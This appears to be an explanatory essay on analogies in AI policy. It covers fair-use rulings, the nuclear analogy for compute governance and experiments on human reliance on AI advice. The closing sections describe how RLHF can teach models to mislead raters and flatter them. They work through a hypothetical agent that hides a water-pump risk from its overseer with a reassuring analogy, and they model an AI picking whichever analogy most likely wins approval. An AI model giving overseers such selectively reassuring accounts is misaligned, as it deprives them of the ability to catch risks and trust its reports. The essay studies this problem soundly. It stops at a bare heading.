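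Montgomery-Reeves also noted that Ross's tool was not generative AI, because it only returned passages from existing opinions. This gives companies such as Anthropic and Meta an obvious way to distinguish the case, but copyright lawyers expect others to test the court's reasoning in generative AI lawsuits almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks those companies have reason for concern. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the merger doctrine wrong and damaged fair use.

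A general chatbot falls between Ross's search engine and Alsup's schoolchildren. It has uses that a novel doesn't, such as writing a poem or translating a letter, but it can also write a novel. Whichever comparison judges make, they will still need evidence of how often people use a chatbot instead of buying a book.

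## Artificial intelligence compared with nuclear technology

Governments deciding who may build AI, and under what limits, often hear it compared to nuclear technology. The comparison has been used to support both restraining AI and racing to build it. In 2023, three leaders of OpenAI proposed an international body for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. In 2024, a US congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AI, referring to the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs.

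*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works whose writers use nuclear history to recommend how to govern AI. These writers point out that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, can do great good or great harm, and matter to military power. But they compare AI to different things, including the years before the first bomb, Cold War deterrence, arms treaties and power plants, so an objection to one comparison may not apply to the others. Some want an AI regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which published the 1975 reactor study.

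The most detailed mapping concerns the materials and steps needed to make a weapon.

| Nuclear weapons | AI | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Advanced chips | Partly. Both are physical, but the number of chips needed for a given ability keeps falling |
| Enrichment | A training run | Partly. Both take a lot of equipment, but no single measurement shows how dangerous a model is |
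| Bomb-grade uranium | A trained model's weights | No. Anyone who has the weights can copy them |
| IAEA inspectors | Inspectors of data centers | Unclear. Counting chips may be feasible, but knowing what they do is harder |
| Hiroshima | Nothing yet | No |

### Chips for uranium

A country can't build a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, so someone who hears that chips are the uranium of AI will infer that whoever controls the chips controls dangerous AI. Sastry and others, whose work Hatz describes, give a good reason to take that inference seriously. Chips are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones, whereas data and algorithms are easy to move and hide. With so few makers, chips should be easier to control than uranium, which many countries mine, but they are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive.

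The amount needed is a bigger problem for the comparison. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, as roughly enough for a bomb when it is in highly enriched uranium. That figure hardly changes because it depends on physics, but the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls as researchers find better methods.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured part of this fall. They trained small models using the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a 2025 model needed about one forty-fourth of the computing power of a 2019 model to reach the same score, so the requirement almost halved every year.

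A fixed limit on computing becomes looser as efficiency improves, unlike a 25-kilogram limit on uranium. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years a limit of C operations permits a model that would originally have needed C × gᵗ. At Patel and Han's rate, g is about 1.9, so after three years the limit permits models that would originally have needed nearly seven times the limit.

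Their models were tiny and their tests were easy, so the rate for the largest models could be quite different. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more as training gets bigger. This would make the saving larger for leading companies, but a group with few chips can't get the full benefit of a published algorithm, so better algorithms are not a simple substitute for more chips.

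Lawmakers already face the problem of a fixed limit on AI training. When Anthropic backed a California AI law, SB 53, it called a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations a starting point. On December 4, 2026, its cofounder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year were trained with less, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) adds that McCandlish thinks the threshold alone could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead since June.

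backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for treaties that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Someone replied that McCandlish had spoken of most Claude models, not all, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Even so, a legislator who thinks of the threshold as a critical mass would expect models below it to be harmless, and that no longer looks safe to assume.

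Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in what models can do, but also that computing power is "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on chips, so the evidence doesn't show that chips have stopped mattering.

### Training runs for enrichment

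Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Power plants usually need 3% to 5% and bombs about 90%, so enrichment plants use centrifuges to raise the share. In the analogy, training an AI model is like enriching uranium because it turns harmless ingredients into a dangerous product, so inspectors should watch for large training runs.

The nuclear analogy works better than it might seem in one respect, because it can lead listeners to doubt, correctly, that a civilian purpose makes an AI program safe. Enriching uranium to the 4% used in reactor fuel takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach the 90% used in weapons, so a country that makes reactor fuel has done most of the enrichment work for a bomb. Similarly, a company that trains a model to find and repair flaws in software has done most of the work of training one to exploit them.

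But the final training run may be a small part of what a company does with its chips. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost around $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. An inspector looking only for big training runs would miss the rest, including the experiments that make the next run more efficient.

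Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the role of these experiments with a simple model:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labor, by people or AI, and C is the computing power available for research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting C directly. Companies would disclose how they use their chips, auditors would check these disclosures, and research that makes models more capable could use no more than 15% of the total computing power. In the paper's example, such research uses about 66% before the limit. If labor stayed the same, Tadepalli's formula implies that progress would slow to (0.15/0.66)^0.45 of its earlier speed, or about half. Larsen and Dean estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by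 about a year. Both results depend on rough assumptions.

This proposal keeps the idea of controlling a physical input, but the comparison with enrichment does little to help enforce it. A centrifuge enriches uranium whatever its owner intends, while a chip can run the same model to answer a customer's question or to test a research idea. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that the boundary is too fuzzy to define perfectly, and would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that companies could cheat a simple system of logs, but think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

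An IAEA inspector can also sample uranium and measure how enriched it is. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies set limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they are better able to understand and monitor their models. But Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

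### Copying the finished product

If someone steals 25 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium, the owner may notice that it is missing. A thief can copy an AI model's weights and leave the original in place. A company that publishes its model's weights can't take them back.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared downloadable AI models with the best models that companies offer to the public but run only on their own computers. On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on a general index of ability 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) put the usual gap at about four months. By contrast, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, even with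 spies inside the Manhattan Project.

If a closed model gained a dangerous ability, governments might therefore have only a few months before anyone could download a similar model. This assumes that dangerous abilities spread as quickly as general ones, which the index can't show. Companies may also have stronger models that they haven't released, which would make the true gap longer.

Chip controls could still help after a model escapes, because running thousands of copies takes thousands of chips. The uranium comparison hides this too, because a group that already has enough material for a bomb doesn't need more uranium to use it.

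### An inspectorate for AI

According to Hatz, most writers who discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress how badly the model fits. Software changes quickly and is harder to monitor than nuclear material. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled the early nuclear programs. Countries also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has given them a shared picture of the harm. The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its rules.

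Baker, whose study Hatz also describes, is more hopeful. He examined how countries verified nuclear arms agreements and argued that an AI treaty might be no harder to verify, provided that inspectors focus on chips and governments prepare the methods in advance. Falling computing requirements weaken this argument but don't refute it. Inspectors could still learn something about what an owner could build from an accurate count of its chips, but they would learn less each year.

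The phrase "IAEA for AI" also leaves out the difficulty of getting rival countries to accept international control. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to Boudreaux, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent and rejected it. Boudreaux argues that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only because the superpowers could by then destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the weapons. A legislator who hears the phrase may picture inspectors visiting data centers without considering why a rival country would let them in.

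### What a failed comparison can teach

Hatz argues that critics miss much of the comparison's value because they judge it only as a source of policies to copy, when it can also supply concepts. Hendrycks and others adapted mutually assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries refrain from racing toward dominance because rivals could sabotage their AI systems. Stafford and others combined an arms race with a patent race, and found that investing in safety could increase the danger by encouraging competitors to release immature systems sooner.

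Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI companies shouldn't put off safety work until the last moment in the hope that secrecy will keep rivals behind. Because politicians once seriously discussed international control of nuclear technology, people can also propose something equally ambitious for AI without seeming naive.

This defense is partly right. People learn something about AI by working out why inspectors can't measure a model the way they measure uranium. But Hatz goes too far in saying that these uses don't rely on similarities. Ord's warning holds only if secrets leak from AI companies much as they leaked from Los Alamos, which needs checking like any other inference from an analogy.

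The review also selected works that draw lessons from nuclear history and make recommendations, so it includes many authors who found the comparison useful. These authors had months to study how the two technologies are alike and how they differ, while an official who is told at a hearing that "chips are the new uranium" hears only about a similarity.

### Electricity instead of uranium

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead compare AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Both transformed society, but people adopted them gradually and kept them under control. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their factories and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy at a similar pace,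 which would leave time to adapt. They oppose restricting AI to a few trusted owners and would rather make society better able to withstand misuse and accidents.

The short lag between leading models and downloadable ones supports the doubts about restriction. The comparison with electricity is also useful for anyone who assumes that a new model will change every workplace within a year. But an attacker can use a new ability on the day it appears, without waiting for the economy to reorganize. Electricity also has no obvious counterpart to the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself, though Tadepalli puts the share below half after allowing for growth in research computing.

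| Risk | Nuclear comparison | Electricity comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A small group uses AI to kill many people | Shows it | Mostly hides it |
| Countries neglect safety in a race | Shows it | Hides it |
| An automated system wrongly refuses someone a loan or benefits | Hides it | Shows it |
| Everyone depends on a few suppliers | Partly shows it | Shows it |
| A model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend | Hides it | Hides it |

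The fifth row matters because uranium and electricity have no aims, so people on either side of the argument over which is the better comparison may overlook the possibility that an AI system will work against its owner.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, trace different laws to different comparisons. They say the European Union's AI Act sorts systems by use because it treats AI as general-purpose infrastructure, like electricity. Regulators therefore tend to look closely only after a company has made the main design choices. Comparisons with nuclear plants and aircraft lead to safety tests before release, based on the assumption that experts can specify the risks in advance. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call this reliance on comparisons an "analogy trap" and would treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, states and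 enterprises. Their proposal is also an analogy, but it draws attention to the risk in the last row.

### Reminders of past wars

An irrelevant comparison can change what people recommend. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 42 political science students how to resolve an imaginary international crisis. Some descriptions contained reminders of the Second World War and others of Vietnam, in details such as whether refugees fled in boxcars or small boats. These details had no bearing on the right policy, yet students reminded of the Second World War favored stronger intervention than those reminded of Vietnam.

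The experiment was small and its participants were students, but expertise may not protect people much from irrelevant comparisons. In two related studies, Gilovich had 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rate imaginary players. They gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. They knew the subject well, so an official who knows little about AI could be at least as easily swayed by a mention of the Manhattan Project.

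Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to government officials at Harvard, suggested a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before relying on a past case, officials should write down what they know about the present one, what is unclear and what they are presuming. They should then list the similarities and differences between the two cases.

One of their cases was the American response to swine flu in 1976. A soldier had died at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. The government vaccinated more than 40 million Americans, but the pandemic never came. A list of differences from 1918 would have included the lack of any known spread beyond the base and the antibiotics that doctors by then had for the pneumonia that often followed the flu.

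Neustadt and May based their argument on cases like this one, not on experiments. Sieck's students seldom mentioned differences when they explained their ratings, which suggests that people wouldn't list differences unless someone required it. Listing them is only a start, though, because some matter more than others. Two differences from uranium are that chips aren't radioactive and that models need fewer of them each year, but the second weakens the case for a fixed limit far more.

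### Officials and the public

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, interviewed nine members of the council that advises North Carolina's government on AI. One of the 13 themes the researchers identified was "reasoning by analogy", which they define as reasoning about AI through other technologies, institutions or areas of policy. They don't report which analogies were most common or whether any changed a recommendation, so the study is evidence that advisers use analogies but not of how well analogies serve them.

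Much of the council's work concerns the state's own systems, such as software that helps decide who is eligible for benefits. Uranium and enrichment have little to do with whether a claimant can learn that AI was involved and challenge the result. One member said that policy "has to be grounded in a specific use case". For eligibility decisions, electricity is a closer comparison than nuclear technology, and an existing appeals process may be a better model than either.

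The public's comparisons are often more personal. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like". They sorted the answers into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. Over that time, the metaphors became warmer and more often made AI seem human. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. The metaphors and the impressions they conveyed explained about 21% of the variation in trust. But people may choose a metaphor to suit an opinion they already hold, and a survey can't separate this from the metaphor's own effect.

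Neither study tested whether a comparison changes support for a law. In experiments on other subjects, metaphors have usually had only a small effect on opinion. The nuclear comparison could have a larger effect because it reminds people of a weapon they already fear, or a smaller one among people who have made up their minds about AI. Researchers could give three groups the same proposal to limit chips, explained with a comparison to uranium, a comparison to electricity, or no comparison. They could first ask whether people support the limit, then whether it would still work if next year's models needed half as many chips.

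## Analogies given to people deciding whether to follow an AI's advice

Comparing AI to uranium or electricity may influence a vote on how to limit it. People who use AI at work decide many times a day whether to accept a particular piece of advice. A loan officer, for example, must decide whether to follow software that would reject an applicant. Experiments on such decisions are the most direct tests of whether an analogy improves an overseer's judgment, because researchers know the right answer to each case and can score the decisions.

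### Following good advice and refusing bad advice

Appropriate reliance means following an AI's advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Trust, by contrast, is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. In 20 of them, people first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. Researchers could then tell whether someone who ended up agreeing with the AI was persuaded by it or already thought the same.

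Two rates then describe what a person does after disagreeing with the AI:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often the person switches when the AI is right and the person was wrong.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often the person holds firm when the AI is wrong and the person was right.

Suppose Maya judges 100 loan applications, each of which she can accept or reject. Alone, she is right on 60, and the AI is right on 75. Both are right on 45 and both are wrong on 10. In the other 45 cases they disagree, and the AI is right in 30 of these and Maya in 15. If she never drops an answer that the AI shares, her final number of right answers is

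45 + 30 × RAIR + 15 × RSR

| What Maya does | RAIR | RSR | Final answers that match the AI's | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0 | 1 | 55 | 60 |
| Weighs each disagreement, usually well | 0.8 | 0.8 | 82 | 81 |
| Always follows the AI | 1 | 0 | 100 | 75 |

Suppose a reassuring analogy persuades Maya to follow the AI every time. She makes six more mistakes if she had been weighing each case, but 15 fewer if she had been ignoring the AI. Her trust goes up either way, so we can't tell whether an analogy helped from a rise in trust or in how often people agree with the AI.

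### As reliable as the weather forecast

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested whether a familiar comparison helps people use an accuracy figure. They paid 281 people online to judge ten loan applications from twelve facts, such as income and credit history, with a small bonus for each right answer. Everyone first decided alone, then saw the system's advice and decided again.

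In the study, 87 people saw only the AI's advice. Another 92 also read that the system was 75% accurate. The remaining 102 read the same figure and a comparison saying that the system was about as reliable as either the five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca covid vaccine, or the punctuality of French trains.

Neither the figure nor the comparisons measurably changed how often people followed the advice. But people who read a comparison made worse decisions, getting 48% right, compared with 55% for those who saw only the figure and 54% for those who saw neither. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. By the researchers' count, the system was right on seven of the ten loans, so anyone who always followed its advice would have scored 70%. In a trial run without advice, 20 people had averaged 43%.

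He and colleagues conclude that familiar comparisons made the accuracy figure easier to understand, but their evidence is thin. Among people who read a comparison, those most familiar with its source rated their understanding of the system at 3.39 out of 5, and those least familiar with it at 2.88. But nobody tested what they understood, and the comparison group as a whole did not rate its understanding clearly higher than the other two groups. As with the geology textbooks, a familiar source may have made people feel they understood the system without helping them understand it.

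Participants also applied their opinions of the things the system was compared to. One usually distrusted weather forecasts and "thought the same of the system". Several knew nothing about French trains. The vaccine comparison has a less obvious flaw. A vaccine that is 75% effective reduces the number of cases by 75%, so if 4% of unvaccinated people fall ill, 1% of vaccinated people do and 99% stay well, whereas the system is right three times out of four. One reader took from the comparison that the system had about a 25% failure rate, which is true of the system but is not what the figure means for a vaccine.

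A follow-up study with 248 other people tested whether a bad choice of source explained the failure. Each person judged twelve loans, four with each comparison, and the system was wrong on one loan in every four. People were far more familiar with the weather forecast than with French trains (5.08 against 1.70 on a six-point scale), yet they relied on the advice about equally with all three comparisons. So a more familiar source probably wouldn't have prevented the failure in the first experiment. Because everyone in the follow-up read comparisons, it couldn't test whether comparisons make decisions worse.

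### Overrated skill

People in the loan experiments often rejected advice that was better than their own judgment, and He and colleagues think this was because participants overrated their skill with numbers and loans. A comparison, such as one to a weather forecast, then reminded participants that the system can be wrong, and they fell back on their own answers, which were worse. The researchers connect this overconfidence to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at a task tend not to realize it.

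This account fits an earlier experiment by Yin and others, in which people relied on a system more after seeing their own score next to the system's. But nobody asked the loan participants how many answers they expected to get right, so their overconfidence is a guess. The account also does not easily explain the drop to 48%. If the comparisons had discouraged people from following the advice, those people should have followed it less than the other groups did, but the experiment found no clear difference.

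Still, the idea points to something all three comparisons left out, which is how often Maya herself is right. Without knowing that, she can't tell whether to follow a system that is right 75% of the time. If she believes she is right 85% of the time, and learns from the forecast exactly how reliable the system is, she will sensibly ignore it. An expert who wanted her to rely on the system would do better to show her the results of a practice round.

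### Beaks, birds and skin cancer

An analogy can also explain why an AI reached a particular conclusion. In *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) extended their 2022 work, in which they had collected 600 such analogies from 100 online workers. The workers saw an AI's judgment of whether the food in a photograph was high in calories, or of what kind of room a photograph showed, along with the objects on which the AI had based that judgment. They then filled in the blanks in a set sentence. For example, chocolate is definitely a sign of high-calorie food, just as a trunk is definitely a sign of an elephant.

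Five experts rated about half of the analogies on nine qualities: how well the parts corresponded, how similar the relations were, whether the analogy would work in other contexts, and whether it was helpful, familiar, simple, open to misunderstanding, grammatical and true.

The true analogies scored well on familiarity (4.19 out of 5) and simplicity (4.11), but only 3.01 on similar relations and 2.66 on corresponding parts. The experts' ratings of helpfulness correlated more strongly with simplicity (0.47) than with similar relations (0.37) or corresponding parts (0.19). According to Gentner's theory, inferences depend on shared relations, so even experts seem to have been partly rating how easy an analogy was to understand.

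The experts also seldom agreed with each other. One worker had written that lemon is seldom found in high-calorie food, much as hair is irrelevant for recognizing a human. Two experts gave this analogy the top score for helpfulness, two gave it the bottom score and the fifth gave it a 2. The experts' overall agreement on helpfulness was 0.14, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Asking an expert to approve an analogy before an overseer hears it may therefore be a weak safeguard.

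The researchers then tested analogies on 280 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about skin cancer. The participants judged whether the spots in 14 photographs were malignant or harmless, with advice from an AI that was right on ten. One group read literal sentences about the features the AI had used, for example that a certain type of streak is a definite sign of malignancy, so its absence suggests the spot is harmless. Another group read the same sentences with analogies added, such as "This is like how a beak is a definite sign of a bird."

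| | Advice only | With literal explanation | With the same explanation and an analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong (RAIR) | 53% | 70% | 54% |
| Knowledge of the warning signs afterward (0 to 1) | Not tested | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Final answers that were right | 63% | 65% | 62% |

The literal explanation made people more willing to accept good advice, but adding the analogy removed that gain. The differences in knowledge and in final answers were small enough to be due to chance. Two other groups, one shown short labels such as "strong evidence" and one that could click to see an analogy, did not clearly do better than people given only the advice either. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups. People who thought the analogies were helpful trusted the AI more, but they did not rely on it differently.

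This is the fairest test of an analogy in any of the AI experiments, because the comparison group read the same literal text. It was not a test of a good analogy, however. The beak conveys how strong a piece of evidence is, but the hard part of the task was spotting the streaks in a photograph. One participant complained that the analogies were "essentially saying water is wet". The beak also makes the evidence sound stronger than it was. The researchers wrote "definitely" when a feature counted heavily in the AI's own calculation, and that calculation gave the wrong answer on four of the 14 photographs. (A beak isn't a definite sign of a bird, for that matter, since turtles have them too.)

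The results for each photograph show a larger problem across the five groups combined. Right advice raised the share of correct answers from 56% to 80%, and wrong advice lowered it from 40% to 22%. Assuming hardly anyone dropped an answer the AI agreed with, people who disagreed with the AI changed their answer about 54% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. They also ended up almost equally confident, at 0.54 after right advice and 0.50 after wrong advice on a scale from −2 to 2.

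### Software described as a mind

Companies and journalists often write that an AI "knows" or "decides" something, which implicitly compares software to a person. Critics worry that this makes people trust AI too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people eight pairs of made-up products, such as two tutoring apps or two self-driving vehicles. In each pair, one description used human-like wording and the other used plain wording.

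When people chose the product they would trust for their own use, they picked the human-like description 51% of the time, and chance could explain the difference from half. However, they preferred human-like wording for recommendation systems and personal assistants and, in the first of the two surveys, plain wording for drones. Some said they picked the product that would do less damage if it failed, a sensible reason unrelated to the wording. The experiment measured stated trust in products that don't exist, so it doesn't show whether human-like wording leads people to follow bad advice.

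In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people short videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. In a first experiment with 470 people, those who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental abilities, including some the video never mentioned. Viewers inferred these unmentioned abilities from the comparison to a companion, since they had nothing else to go on.

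In August 2025, another 604 people watched one of the videos or none, then answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that people can dive at a sunken city and then that the authorities have banned diving there. People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. So the companion video changed what people believed about language models but had no visible effect on how much they relied on one.

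The machine video did make people warier of contradictions. Its viewers accepted 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all participants, and they accepted consistent answers as readily as other people did. Of the results in these experiments, this comes closest to showing that an analogy can help people react to a warning sign. But the added wariness could hardly have improved their scores, because the researchers had made contradictory answers correct as often as consistent ones. In ordinary use, a contradiction is probably a better sign of an error than it was here.

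Comparing an AI to a companion may do more harm when people decide what to tell it than when they decide whether to believe it. *Metaphors as Scaffolds* (2026) describes young people who imagined an AI assistant as Dobby, the loyal house-elf from the Harry Potter books. They came to trust it within minutes and felt safe confiding in it, without considering where the information would go. Unlike Dobby, who keeps his friends' secrets, a company may store what people tell its assistant. The study was exploratory and had no comparison group.

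### Explanations from language models

The loan and skin cancer systems were small, specialized programs that were right about 70% of the time. The language models of 2026 are far more capable and can generate arguments for their answers. Recent experiments with language models have mostly tested plain explanations rather than analogies, but they also measure whether people accept right advice and whether they reject wrong advice.

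Explanations usually make advice more persuasive without making errors easier to see. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people GPT-4o's predictions about whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. People followed both right and wrong predictions more often when they were given written reasons, and their accuracy stayed about the same. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

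Explanations did much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. With a language model's explanation, people agreed with 89.2% of its right answers, up from 62.5%, and answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions it got wrong, up from 27.5%. Their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%.

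The type of task probably explains much of the difference. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument, so a reader can spot a bad explanation. But the facts about a student don't settle whether the student will pass, and a fluent explanation of a wrong prediction can sound as good as an explanation of a right one. People who couldn't recognize the streaks in the skin cancer photographs had a similar problem.

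### How often an AI fails and when

Comparing the AI to a weather forecast gives Maya the same information about every loan. It can make her more or less willing to follow the AI in general, but it can't help her decide which loans to follow it on. If she knows only the AI's overall accuracy, and it is more accurate than she is, the best she can do is always follow it, which gives her 75 right answers out of 100.

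Now suppose that 20 of the 100 applicants are self-employed, and that the AI is right on only 5 of those 20 but on 70 of the other 80. Its overall accuracy is still 75%. If someone tells Maya that it often gets self-employed applicants wrong, she can use her own judgment on those 20 and follow the AI on the other 80. If she is right on 60% of the 20, as she is in general, she gets 70 + 12 = 82 right, seven more than if she followed the AI on every applicant. Once she has decided to follow the AI, understanding the 75% figure better would not get her any more right answers.

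He, Buijsman and Gadiraju describe an experiment in which Barilli and others compared medical risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 900 to drawing a red ball from a jar. The comparison lowered people's ratings of both risks by one point on a seven-point scale, but it didn't help them tell the larger risk from the smaller one.

An analogy could describe when a system fails. Maya might hear that the AI is like a bank clerk who has only ever dealt with people on a regular salary. She would infer that it will struggle with self-employed applicants, and she might infer the same about students and retired people without being told. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju suggest using analogies to explain that a system is less reliable on unusual cases, but neither of their experiments tested this. The analogy would also mislead her, because an inexperienced clerk usually knows when a case is unfamiliar and asks a colleague,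 whereas an AI may advise on a self-employed applicant with no sign of doubt.

Some methods help people judge individual cases without an analogy. Raees and Papangelis found improvements in experiments that gave people a second opinion, or that made them think about a case before they could accept the AI's answer. Displaying the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect in the study they cite. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes explanations that list features to look for in a text and leave the verdict to the reader. Such explanations at least direct attention to the case.

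As AI systems improve, knowing their overall accuracy helps an overseer less and less in deciding which cases to check. Suppose a system is right on 990 cases out of 1,000, and Maya, who oversees it, would be right on 600 by herself. She should follow it every time unless she has some way to identify the ten errors. An analogy that perfectly conveyed the system's reliability would give her no reason to examine any case, including those ten.

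## Explanations written by AI systems for the people who judge them

In the loan and skin cancer experiments, the researchers wrote the comparisons and gained nothing if people followed the advice. But people who oversee AI systems will often get their analogies from the system they are judging. Suppose an AI agent has rewritten the software that runs a city's water pumps, and an official must approve the change. She can't follow the code, so she asks the agent what it does, and it answers that the software works like a thermostat, turning pumps on when the pressure drops and off when it recovers. This may be true, but it leaves out that every pump now depends on a single sensor. The analogy could even make that seem acceptable, because many houses have only one thermostat and nobody worries about it.

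The agent has more information about the change than the official does, and its developer may have trained it partly on whether people liked its answers.

### How training can reward a convincing answer

Developers commonly train AI models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers or choose the better of two. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, then adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

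The developer wants correct answers, but this training raises a score that only predicts people's approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that raters short of time miss subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, long or flattering. A reward model that predicts their ratings well will therefore give such answers high scores. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model planning to deceive.

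Flattery is the best-known result. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs, and reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. For the same reason, an AI system might give an official who already likes the new pump software an analogy that makes it sound even better.

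### Picking the most approvable of five

Suppose an AI system can choose among many analogies to describe a project, and each has a 30% chance of hiding the risk that should decide whether the project is approved. Overseers approve 90% of the time when the analogy hides the risk and 40% of the time when it shows it. If the system picks one analogy at random, overseers approve 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55% of the time. Of those approvals, 0.27/0.55, or 49%, follow an analogy that hides the risk.

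Suppose the system drafts five analogies and offers the one most likely to win approval. It will offer one that hides the risk if any of the five does, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%. Overseers then approve more often, and 92% of their approvals follow an analogy that hides the risk.

| Analogies to choose from | Chosen analogy hides the risk | Overseers approve | Approvals that rest on a hidden risk |
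|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 55% | 49% |
| 3 | 66% | 73% | 81% |
| 5 | 83% | 82% | 92% |
| 10 | 97% | 89% | 99% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The calculation also assumes that each analogy's flaws are independent. If a system tends to leave the same risk out of all five, choosing among them makes less difference.

The analogies in the last row are no worse than those in the first. If the system had the same five drafts but chose one that showed the risk whenever it could, only about 0.5% of approvals would rest on a hidden risk. The overseer sees one analogy either way and can't tell what the system discarded. She could ask to see all five. There is a 99.8% chance that at least one shows the risk, though she would still have to notice it.

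If a model gets higher scores in training for analogies that people approve, it will produce more like them over many rounds. The first analogy it offers may then be one that people are likely to approve, even if it never drafts several and chooses among them.

### Models trained for approval

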